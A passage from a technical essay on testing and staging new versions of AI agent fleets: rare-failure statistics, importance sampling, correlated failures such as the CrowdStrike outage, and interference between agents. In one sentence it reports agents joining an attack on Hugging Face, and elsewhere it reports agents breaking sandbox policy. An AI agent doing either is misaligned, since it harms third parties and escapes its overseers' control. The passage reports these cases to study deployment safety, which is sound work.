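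The rule of three also applies to checking the assumption. To show that no more than 1 in 4,000 of B's attempts gets through, the operator needs 12,000 attempts with none getting through. Even with B on the whole fleet, that would take 1,200 days. The operator could produce attempts faster in a sandbox, but they would be useful only if they resembled the ones B makes in live use.

The driving data suggest that the assumption can fail by a large factor. About 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes involved a serious injury or a death, compared with 5.7% for human drivers. In this case the error would be cautious, because looking only at injury crashes would underestimate Waymo's advantage. The human figure depends on the correction for unreported crashes, and Waymo's depends on about three crashes with a serious injury or death, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

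Zhao, Salako and colleagues are particularly wary of disengagements as a precursor. A disengagement occurs when a safety driver takes over from the automated system. Drivers sometimes take over because the ride is uncomfortable or because they don't trust the car in an unfamiliar situation, and they sometimes miss a danger that passes without consequence. They may also pay less attention as the system improves, so a falling disengagement rate can mean a safer car or a less watchful driver. A company judged by this rate has an incentive to lower it. Even a real downward trend doesn't show that the latest update is safe, because one bad update can break the trend without anyone knowing until the next failure.

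Near misses are still worth collecting because they show engineers how failures begin. A sudden rise in near misses after an update is a good reason to stop, but a fall is much weaker evidence that a version is safe.

### Weighting failures by severity

The operator could also combine common and rare failures in one score. Suppose it gives a wrong refund a weight of 1 and a deletion a weight of 10,000. If A sends a wrong refund once in 10,000 tasks, wrong refunds and deletions each add 100 points a day to A's expected score.

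The weights reflect what the operator cares about, but they add no information about deletions. On 99 days in 100, the fleet under A has no deletions and scores about 100, and on the remaining day it scores about 10,100. The score is therefore far noisier than a count of refunds.

A short test can also hide which version does more harm. Suppose B halves the rate of wrong refunds but triples the rate of deletions. On the whole fleet, B's expected harm score would be 350 points a day, against 200 for A. But in a ten-day test at an even split, there is about an 82% chance that neither version deletes anything, and B would then appear half as harmful as A.

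Severity helps more when it comes in degrees. Suppose one task in 10,000 wrongly deletes more than 10 records, and one in a million wrongly deletes more than 100. If the pattern continues, one in 100 million wrongly deletes more than 1,000. The operator could estimate the first two rates from ten days of logs. The third rests on the added assumption that the pattern continues, which would fail if a single command could erase a whole table.

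Each category should also include all more severe outcomes. Waymo counts crashes with a serious injury "or worse" because a system that caused deaths but few serious injuries would otherwise look safer than it is.

### Looking for danger on purpose

The operator can also make rare situations common in a test and correct for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Let $f(x)$ be how often situation $x$ occurs in real use and $g(x)$ how often it occurs in the test. If $F_i$ is 1 when test task $i$ fails and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated failure rate after $N$ test tasks is

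$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,F_i .$$

Suppose deletions happen only when a customer has two databases with nearly the same name, which occurs in 1 task in 100,000. In those tasks, version A deletes the wrong database 1 time in 1,000, and version B 3 times in 1,000. The operator builds a simulation in which half of all tasks have this feature, so each failure among them counts as 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, of a failure. About 23,000 simulated tasks, divided evenly between the versions, would produce the 23 failures needed for the comparison. A simulation that kept the feature at its real frequency would need 1.15 billion tasks.

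The saving depends on knowing which kinds of task are dangerous. Suppose B also deletes a database in 1 ordinary task in 10 million, for a reason nobody has thought of. Its true rate is then more than four times what the operator believes. The simulation includes only about 5,750 ordinary tasks under B, so the chance of seeing this second fault is less than 1 in 1,000. If it did appear, that one failure, with a weight of about 2, would push the estimate to more than a thousand times the true rate. The method is unbiased, but here almost every test gives an estimate that is too low.

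The operator also has to know how often each situation occurs in real use. If only one situation is dangerous, an error in its estimated frequency affects both versions equally and doesn't change their ranking. But if A is safer in one dangerous situation and B in another, such an error can reverse the ranking.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) apply the technique to driving in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. They built a traffic simulation from recordings of human drivers, made dangerous encounters more frequent, and reweighted the results. Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed an estimated 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate they give for an average human driver. They also found that the car stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, a fault the developers then fixed.

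That result is useful, but a system this unsafe doesn't need importance sampling, since ordinary simulation would produce 23 crashes in under 8,000 miles. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the method is for a system that crashes once in millions of miles. Liu, Yan and colleagues also cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. An operator who makes only the obviously dangerous situations more common could miss many of these crashes.

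For language models, researchers can oversample the model's answers as well as its situations. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) draw answers to a question from a deliberately unsafe model and weight each one by how much less likely the tested model is to give it. With 500 answers, they can estimate the probability of a harmful behaviour that occurs about once in 10,000 answers. A sample of 500 answers from the tested model itself would have only about a 5% chance of including that behaviour.

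*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the same principle for a fixed prompt and notes that the search may also reveal how the failure happens. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no second model. It starts many answers from the tested model and keeps moving computation towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the rare event.

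A fleet's failure rate depends on all the prompts that customers send, so an estimate for one prompt is not enough to determine it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the chance of severe overuse of computing resources in 12 models and finds that the estimates vary substantially with both the set of prompts and the model. Failure rates are also harder to estimate for agents, because a task can run for dozens of steps and the agent receives replies from outside the model.

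### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that haven't happened yet. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour, by giving it to a model many times or by reading off the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. A query that has never caused a failure may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. They then use the riskiest queries in a small sample to predict how risky the riskiest queries will be in a much larger one.

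Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. They assume that for large $n$

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi(n) + b, \qquad \psi(n) = -\ln\bigl(-\ln Q(n)\bigr),$$

and find $a$ and $b$ by fitting a line to the ten riskiest queries in the sample. The result is easier to see in powers of ten. Suppose the top query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the top query in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the method assumes that it will shrink by a third with every further tenfold increase. The top query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the top query in a million about 6.5%.

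The test used Claude models from 2024 and requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. Samples of 100 to 1,000 queries were used to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The typical error was still about a factor of 50. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given risk were better, with a typical error of a factor of six or seven.

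An operator who wants to know whether B is three times as bad as A needs more accuracy than that. Some of the error might be the same for both versions and cancel out, but the closest test of this is not encouraging. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of two models would find the more dangerous query on a fixed computing budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100.

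An underestimate of the failure rate can lead an operator to release a dangerous version, while an overestimate wastes effort. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that can penalise underestimates more heavily and still works when an estimate is exactly zero.

Jones and colleagues forecast to at most a thousand times the size of their samples. To stay within that range, an operator interested in 100 million tasks would need a sample of 100,000. Running each of them 100 times to measure its elicitation probability would take 10 million simulated runs, which is far fewer than 1.15 billion but would still take the whole fleet ten days.

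The forecasts also assume that queries in deployment come from the same mix as those in the sample. Jones and colleagues note that this may not hold when users find new uses for a model or attackers adapt to it. They suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release so that the forecasts reflect the queries people send.

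## When many units fail together

Most of the calculations so far assume that failures happen independently. That is risky for a fleet of agents, because every agent running B has the same model, prompt and tools. If B misreads a new date format in customers' orders, 5,000 agents may misread it on the same morning.

When many units fail together because they share a flaw and meet the same trigger, engineers call it a common-cause failure. This differs from interference, covered in the next section, where one unit's version changes the outcomes of other units. To tell them apart, the operator can ask whether an agent would still have failed if it had been the only one running. An agent that misreads a date would still have failed, but one that waits forever for a record locked by another agent would not have.

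### What shared conditions do to the evidence

Suppose $m$ agents work under the same conditions on the same day. Each agent's outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two outcomes have correlation $r$. The variance of the average then includes $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

$$\operatorname{var}(\bar Y) = \frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\,r\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\,r\bigr].$$

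The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing $m$ by it gives the number of independent agents that would produce an equally precise average. With 5,000 agents and $r = 0.01$, the design effect is about 51, so the average is as precise as one from about 98 independent agents.

A correlation $r$ of 0.01 is easy to overlook. An agent running B has about a 3% chance of a harmful failure on any given day, and $r$ would be 0.01 if the day's conditions typically moved that chance up or down by 1.7 percentage points.

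Adding more agents barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed $1/r$, which is 100 here. A group of 100 agents is equivalent to 50 independent ones, and the whole fleet of 10,000 is equivalent to only 99. If conditions on different days are unrelated, 100 agents running for 50 days are equivalent to about 2,500 independent agent-days, compared with 98 for 5,000 agents on a single day, which has the same exposure.

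### What they do to the harm

Correlation does not change the expected number of failures, which is 150 a day with B on 5,000 agents. The daily total typically differs from 150 by about 12 if the agents fail independently, but by about 86 if $r = 0.01$. If the daily failure rate follows a beta distribution, a common model for a probability that varies, this correlation raises the chance of more than 300 failures in a day from practically zero to about 6%.

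An operator who calculates a harm budget without allowing for units failing together can far exceed it. Li and colleagues assume in their phased-release algorithm that outcomes are independent across units and stages. They also prove a more general guarantee that lets the distribution of outcomes vary between units and over time but still requires independence.

The algorithm allows for the possibility that B is worse than A every day, but not for shared flaws that matter only on some days. Suppose the first stage goes well and the rule raises B to 4,800 agents, as in the earlier example. If B is as safe as A on average, it will have about 48 failures a day, and the formula allows for chance variation of about 7. But if $r$ is 0.01, and the conditions that cause the shared failures would not have affected A, the variation is about 48, which is more than the entire budget of 30.

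Suppose, as an extreme case, that a trigger appears on 1% of days and makes every agent running B fail once. Whenever it appears, any stage with more than 30 agents on B exceeds the budget. In a release with ten one-day stages, all larger than that, the chance of this happening is 9.6%, nearly twice the 5% risk that the operator accepted. The size of the loss is even more worrying, because the rule raises B's share after clean days, so the trigger may well appear when thousands of agents are running B. With 4,800 agents on B, it would cause 160 times as many failures as the budget allows.

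The confidence horizon has a similar weakness. Bishop and colleagues model mishaps on different trips or tasks as independent, and consider this an acceptable approximation when mishaps are rare. That seems reasonable for a few vehicles on different roads, but less so for thousands of agents that all receive the same faulty update. Suppose the whole fleet runs B for one day and completes 1,000,000 tasks without a mishap. With the assumptions used earlier, the horizon is five times that many tasks, which would take 100 agents 500 days. But if the only danger is a trigger that either appears on a given day or doesn't, the operator has seen just one day without a mishap, and the same formula supports only five more days.

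### Fewer agents for longer

An operator with 5,000 agent-days for testing B can allocate them in several ways. The table below uses the same trigger, which appears on 1% of days, and leaves out ordinary failures.

| Agents running B | Days | Chance that the trigger appears | Failures on the day it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 1% | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 39% | 100 |
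| 10 | 500 | 99% | 10 |

Running 100 agents for 50 days is about 39 times as likely to reveal the trigger as running 5,000 agents for one day, and the worst single-day loss is one-fiftieth as large. If the operator never stopped the test early, each plan would cause 50 of these failures on average. The operator can lower that average by withdrawing B after the first bad day, except in the one-day plan, which is over by then.

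The operator should therefore cap the number of agents running B at once, and spread the exposure over time and different conditions. The harm budget determines the cap. If a trigger can make each agent fail once before anyone reacts, and the budget is 30 failures, B should run on no more than 30 agents. The cap makes the test slower but still feasible. The sequential test described earlier needs about seven failures in B to detect a threefold increase, and 30 agents running the real B would produce them in about eight days.

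Rare triggers require a much longer wait. The rule of three applies again, with days instead of tasks, so the operator needs about 300 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a trigger that appears on 1% of days, however many agents run B. Few operators will wait that long to test every prompt edit.

The operator can save some of that time by choosing the conditions. Some triggers follow the calendar, such as the end of the month, when customers close their books. Any 50 consecutive days include a month-end, but a day chosen at random has only about a 1 in 30 chance of being one. An operator who can't wait for the next month-end could run B in simulation on the records from the last one. The simulation can also include outages, changed file formats and sudden surges in orders.

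A small group can also miss conditions that affect only part of the fleet. If the trigger affects only agents whose customers use one particular bank, and those agents are 1% of the fleet, a random group of 100 has about a 36% chance of containing none of them. Random choice prevents bias, but the operator should also make sure the group includes each large customer, region and type of task.

A good B eventually has to run on the whole fleet, and the cap no longer applies. The loss then depends on how quickly the operator can stop. If 10,000 agents would each fail once at scattered times over a day, and the operator can detect the problem and switch versions within ten minutes, about 70 will fail. If they all fail in the same minute, for example when a contract expires at midnight, even a fast rollback comes too late. Starting the agents' overnight jobs at different times would give the operator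 a chance to react.

### What a random split still shows

The loss of information is much smaller when the operator compares two versions at the same time. If the day's conditions affect A and B equally, they move both averages together. With $m$ agents on each version, the variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{var}(\bar Y_B - \bar Y_A) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{m}\,(1-r).$$

The factor that grew with $m$ no longer appears. With 5,000 agents, we can estimate the difference between B and A as precisely as with slightly more than 5,000 independent agents, but B's own failure rate only as precisely as with 98 independent agents.

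Comparing versions one after another gives no such protection. Suppose that on 1% of days, a trigger makes every agent fail once, whichever version it runs. If the fleet runs A for a week and B for a week, there is about a 13% chance that only one version is exposed to the trigger.

A shared trigger can still distort Wald's test, which assumes a constant ratio of B's failures to A's. On an ordinary day at an even split, A has 50 failures and the real B has 150. On a day when the trigger affects everyone, the counts are 5,050 and 5,150, so the difference is still 100 but the ratio has fallen from 3 to 1.02. If the operator has also set a threshold for clearing B, about 21 failures shared equally between the versions are enough to reach it, and the test will clear a version that is three times worse. The operator can avoid this by setting aside failures that engineers have traced to the same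 external trigger in both groups and continuing the test with the rest.

A trigger that affects only B produces 5,000 failures in one group and none in the other. Random assignment makes it almost certain that B was responsible, which is reason enough to withdraw it. But the 5,000 failures all came from one event, so they are little evidence of whether the trigger will return next week or next year. A margin of error based on differences between agents applies only to the days of the test. For a forecast, the operator should calculate the difference between the versions on each day and see how much it varies from day to day, treating each day as one observation.

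### When a clean record stops helping

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extend conservative Bayesian inference to cases where an assessor doubts that test results are independent. They give several reasons why failures may cluster. A system may receive a run of similar inputs that all expose the same fault, its surroundings may become more demanding, or one failure may corrupt its internal state and make the next more likely.

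In this model, each task fails with probability $x$ overall, and with probability $\lambda$ if the task before it failed. If $\lambda = x$, the tasks are independent, as in the earlier calculations. If $\lambda = 1$, every task has the same outcome as the one before, so the chance of seeing no failures is $1-x$, however many tasks are run.

Suppose B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing any given task. If failures are independent across tasks, B has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 100,000 tasks without a failure. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 99.99%. A long record without failures is therefore strong evidence of safety only if the assessor can rule out strong correlation.

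Even slight doubt that test results are independent can greatly weaken the conclusions drawn from them. In one example, the assessor has some confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, but does not think the system could be free of faults. After 100,000 tests without a failure, an assessor who assumes independence can be 99% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 21,000. If the assessor instead gives positive correlation a probability of only 0.35%, the upper limit at 99% confidence rises to 1 in 10.

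More clean tests can even lower the assessor's confidence. If tasks are independent, a system that fails once in 100,000 tasks is unlikely to complete a million without a failure. As the clean record grows, the assessor has to consider explanations other than a low failure rate, such as the tests all being easy or the method for detecting failures being broken.

This doesn't happen if the system might be free of faults, because such a system would also produce an endless clean record. But the doubt still limits how confident the assessor can become. With prior confidence $\theta$ that there are no faults and prior probability $\phi$ of positive correlation, confidence that the failure rate is below a small limit $b$ approaches

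$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-b)\,\phi}.$$

In the earlier example, the operator was 92% confident that the fleet's deletion check had no gaps. If the operator also puts the probability of positive correlation at 5%, confidence cannot rise above about 95%, no matter how many clean tasks follow.

Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption for a real fleet, and the model describes tasks done one after another, not by thousands of agents at once. But a milder version of the problem is realistic, because the fleet completes 100,000 tasks in less than two and a half hours and the same conditions could easily hold throughout. According to Salako and Zhao, the assessor needs other evidence to rule out the pessimistic explanations. An operator could record how many month ends, outages and format changes B has been through, and add some known failures to the logs to check that the monitoring detects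 them.

A few isolated failures can help in the long run because they show that the outcomes aren't perfectly correlated, so later successes count as stronger evidence. Consecutive failures take more successes to make up for than isolated ones.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. On July 19, 2024, the company sent a new configuration file to Windows machines around the world. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the file was live for 78 minutes before the company reverted it, and more than eight million devices crashed.

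CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a flaw in a feature the company had added five months earlier, in February. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as configuration files accepted any value for the 21st input, because the software didn't need to read it. An addition in the July file required a specific value, so the software tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

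Every affected machine had the same flaw and received the same trigger within the same 78 minutes, so the machines could fail together without influencing one another.

The company had tested the feature and had already released several files that used it without trouble. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company as saying that it released the July file on the basis of that testing, done in March, those earlier releases, and its trust in the program that checks such files. But none of the earlier files had used the 21st input. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value for it, and the checking program wrongly assumed that the code would supply 21 inputs. More tests and releases of the same kind would not have revealed the flaw.

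A cap on simultaneous exposure would have worked well here. The trigger was in the file itself, and the crash happened the next time Windows sent the software a certain kind of notification, so a trial on a thousand machines would probably have revealed the fault quickly, without waiting for a rare day. Reverting the file could not undo the crashes that had already happened, and about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were online again by July 29, ten days later. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, with a waiting period after each expansion, and lets customers choose when and where to install such files.

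A revised refund policy or price list that all the agents read could make them fail at once, as CrowdStrike's file did to the machines that received it. If A and B share the flaw and receive the new document at the same moment, splitting the fleet between them offers no protection. An operator who stages only new models and prompts would have to release such documents in stages too.

### Whether a mixed fleet is safer

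An operator might keep both versions running permanently, hoping that no single trigger will affect every agent. How well this works depends on whether A and B fail on the same days. Suppose each version has a trigger on 1% of days, which makes every agent running that version fail once.

| Fleet | Days with 5,000 failures | Days with 10,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| All on one version | none | 1% |
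| Half on each, unrelated triggers | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| Half on each, half of A's bad days also bad for B | 1% | 0.5% |

The average is 100 failures a day in every row, so mixing versions changes only how the failures are distributed. Mixing makes the worst days a hundred times rarer if the versions have unrelated triggers, but only twice as rare if they share half their bad days.

Engineers have studied a similar question since the 1970s, when some proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and the programs vote on each answer. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested its main assumption, that the programs would fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program to decide when to launch a missile interceptor, all from the same specification, and ran the programs on a million random cases. The programs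 failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

One reason programs fail together is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of cases are hard, and each program has a 50% chance of failing on a hard case and never fails on an easy one. Each program's overall failure rate is then 0.5%. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail in 0.0025% of cases. Instead, they both fail in 0.25% of cases, a hundred times as many, even if they were developed separately.

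In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. On a million random cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Using different languages did little to prevent shared failures. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both sometimes failed, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

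Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Many programs needed the smallest circle that encloses three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, and agents could easily share that sort of error. If a refund policy sets a limit of 30 days without specifying whether the period starts at purchase or delivery, A and B may well guess the same way.

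Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three deciding by majority. The difference is this large mainly because one very bad program failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting protected against that program's unusual mistakes, but the worst groups still failed on 419 cases because their members shared a fault. A mixed fleet doesn't get even this benefit, since its agents work on different tasks and don't vote.

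How the versions differ also matters. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by twelve language models on 224 problems. On ordinary tests, about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, about 72% did. When programs from the same model voted in groups of five, they achieved about a quarter of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. Groups with more than one model achieved 44%.

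Programs written under different prompting strategies overlapped in their failures about as much as programs written under the same strategy. If the same is true of agents, an operator who makes B by editing A's prompt should expect the two versions to share most of their triggers. The study used short contest problems and mostly small or older models, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

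Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by random guessing. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong. An operator therefore can't assume that models from different suppliers will have different weaknesses.

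The design effect shows roughly how little variety may be left. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, so three people are worth between 1.9 and 2.5. Forecasting is very different from sending refunds, and these models are no longer new, but the result is in the same direction as those of the programming studies.

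Keeping a mix for safety also adds failures if one version is worse. In the running example, leaving half the fleet on B would cause 100 extra failures every day while giving some protection against rare bad days. A mix makes more sense when the versions are about equally safe and use different models. The operator can estimate the protection beforehand by recreating the days when A failed badly and running B on them in simulation. If B fails on most of the same days, the mix gives little protection.

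## When units influence one another

Agents in a mixed fleet may share files, notes and queues, so mistakes by B's agents can change how often A's agents fail. This is called interference, and it violates an assumption behind the case for random assignment.

That case gave each agent two potential outcomes, one under A and one under B. With interference, an agent's outcome also depends on which versions all the other agents run. The operator wants to compare a fleet entirely on B with a fleet entirely on A:

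$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\{Y_i(\text{all } B) - Y_i(\text{all } A)\}.$$

When units influence one another, random assignment still makes the two groups alike, but neither group shows how a fleet running only its version would behave.

### How one agent affects another

Units can influence one another most obviously through shared files and memory. In the workflows that *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines, agents communicate only by reading and writing to a common workspace, so later agents can pick up an earlier agent's wrong figure. Such errors are hard to filter out. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of a stored note that Alice graduated in 2015 when the source says 2012. The false note is as relevant, new and recent as a true one would be, so a memory system that selects on those qualities will keep it. The note can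 then corrupt every later step that relies on it.

Agents can also influence one another. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes "memory contagion", in which a bias in stored records passes to later agents that share the memory. The survey also warns of conflicts when many agents write to the same store at once.

Agents can also influence one another through messages. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, the research organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is evidence that an agent's behaviour can depend on other agents.

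The other two ways units influence one another are competition for a limited resource, such as a payment service that caps requests per minute, and training on data that both versions produced.

In the *AGENT-RISK* relay described earlier, Zhao and colleagues found that the second agent broke the sandbox's policy less often in the first agent's workspace than in a clean one, so the first agent's work improved the second's behaviour. Both agents broke the policy in 8.5% of 1,600 relays, compared with about 2% expected if their violations were independent, though some of the difference is probably because both agents faced the same risky tasks. The experiment shows that agents can affect each other through files, but because both agents were copies of one version, it doesn't show how much a bad version would harm a good one.

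### When interference hides a difference

In the running example, an all-A fleet fails in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and an all-B fleet fails in 3 of every 10,000. Suppose now that B does part of its harm by spoiling files that other agents read.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, model this kind of influence as a network. Adapted to failures and simplified, their model gives agent $i$ a failure rate of

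$$\beta_{z_i} + \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\gamma_{z_j},$$

where $z_i$ is the agent's version, $\beta$ is the part of the rate due to that version, $w_{ij}$ is the share of agent $i$'s reading that comes from agent $j$, and $\gamma$ is the harm done by reading the other agent's files. Per 10,000 tasks, let $\beta$ be 1 for A and 2 for B, and let $\gamma$ be 0 for A and 1 for B.

With the fleet split evenly, half of what every agent reads comes from B. A's agents therefore fail 1.5 times in 10,000 tasks and B's fail 2.5 times. B looks about 1.7 times as bad as A when it is three times as bad. The measured difference is 1 failure per 10,000 tasks instead of the true 2, because the comparison leaves out the harm that falls on both groups.

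This is enough to make the sequential test described earlier unreliable. At an even split, B now has 62.5% of the failures instead of 75%. In a test for a threefold increase, each failure then lowers the log likelihood ratio very slightly, on average. If the operator has set thresholds for both withdrawing and clearing B, the test is about as likely to end in clearing it as in withdrawing it.

### When interference exaggerates a difference

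Now suppose A and B are equally safe, and every agent must get a fraud check before sending a refund, from a service that is sometimes overloaded. An agent that waits too long sends the refund unchecked, and some of those refunds are wrong. While waiting, A repeats its request every second and B every ten seconds.

In a fleet with only one version, all agents have the same chance of getting through, and 1 task in 10,000 fails. In a mixed fleet, A's agents push ahead of B's. If this makes B's agents three times as likely to fail as A's, with the overall rate unchanged, an even split gives 0.5 failures per 10,000 tasks for A and 1.5 for B. The operator withdraws B because it appears three times worse, although switching the whole fleet to B would have kept the failure rate at 1 in 10,000.

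The table gives failures per 10,000 tasks in both examples.

| B's share of the fleet | Spoiled files: A | Spoiled files: B | Competition: A | Competition: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 1% | 1.01 | 2.01 | 0.98 | 2.94 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.36 | 1.07 |
| All | – | 3 | – | 1 |

When units compete, the gap between the versions is widest when B's share is smallest, so a cautious first stage gives the most misleading result. Han, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation*, show a similar pattern in a LinkedIn test run in a competitive marketplace, where the measured difference fell as more units received the new treatment.

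### When the versions learn from each other's data

Brennan and colleagues use the term "symbiosis bias" for the bias that arises when two recommendation algorithms train on shared data. They found signs of it in a test on a large recommender system, where the new algorithm promoted recently published content in a quarter of countries. In the other countries, people whose tastes overlapped more with those of the treated countries also began to view more of this content, apparently because the old algorithm had learned from the new one's data. They compared countries before and during the test, and they don't consider this evidence fully rigorous.

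Sharing data between two algorithms can reverse their ranking in a test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* analyses a greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best average so far. On its own, it can settle on a bad option after an unlucky start, and its expected loss grows in proportion to time. When it shares data with an algorithm that keeps trying alternatives, its expected loss stays below a fixed amount. The other algorithm incurs the losses from exploring, so the greedy one performs better in the test but does badly once it runs alone.

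A fleet comparison could go wrong in the same way. Suppose A's agents occasionally try different ways of settling a disputed refund and record what worked in shared notes, while B's agents only copy the best method in the notes. B would look safer because A's agents make the mistakes that both versions learn from. If B then replaced A across the fleet, no agents would try other methods, so nobody would discover that the best method had changed.

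The ranking is still correct if the worse algorithm is worse because it experiments too much. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* proposes checking the ranking by watching total performance as the apparent winner's share rises. If total performance gets worse, the ranking is probably wrong. This warning can come very late, though. In the simulation described earlier, the total loss rose sharply only shortly before full release.

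### Detecting interference during a phased release

Engineers at LinkedIn used to look for interference by checking whether the measured difference changed as the new version's share grew. This check would catch the interference in the competition example but miss it in the spoiled-files example, where the difference is 1 at every share. A's failure rate changes as the share grows in both examples, so the operator should track it too.

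A's rate also changes when tasks get harder, so Han and colleagues compare agents with one another. They take units that kept the same version through two stages and measure how much each one's outcome changed. They then check whether the change was larger for units more exposed to the new version, such as agents whose close colleagues had moved to B. To see how strong a pattern chance would produce, they shuffle the other units' assignments many times and repeat the calculation.

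The false-alarm rate holds even if the operator guesses wrong about who influences whom, but a bad guess makes interference harder to detect. If all 10,000 agents read the same file equally, they all have the same exposure, so the test has nothing to compare.

The stages of a release can also help to estimate the full effect. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (2022) uses repeated measurements during a rollout, so the experimenter doesn't need to know the network. In the spoiled-files example, the fleet has 100 failures a day with no agents on B and 120 with 10% on B. A straight line through these two points gives 300 with all agents on B, which is correct. But with only one day at each share, the estimated increase of 200 has a standard error of about 150, and any change in the tasks between the two days adds further error.

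### Assigning whole groups

If agents that share files all run the same version, B's errors mostly affect agents running B. Suppose the fleet consists of 100 groups of 100 agents, and each agent does 90% of its reading within its group. With half the groups on B, A fails 1.05 times in 10,000 tasks and B fails 2.95 times. The measured difference is 1.9, close to the true difference of 2.

Assigning whole groups to a version leaves fewer independent comparisons. If outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is about 2, so 10,000 agents provide about as much information as 5,000 independent ones. With few groups, the test may be unable to reach a conclusion. Four groups allow only six ways to choose two for B, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six. Reaching the usual 5% significance level takes at least six groups. Putting B on 1% of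 this fleet means giving it to a single group, and the operator then can't tell the version's effect from the group's.

Groups that rarely interact may also be hard to find. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) describes a way to check whether grouping helps. Airbnb divided its listings into groups, then randomly split the groups into two sets. In one set, each listing was assigned to treatment or control individually; in the other, each group was assigned as a whole. A difference between the two sets' estimates of the treatment's effect suggests interference. An operator with enough groups could do the same.

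### Separating the versions' data

The operator can instead assign agents individually and give each version its own copy of the files and memory. B's errors then can't reach A's agents through those files, though the versions may still compete for the same services.

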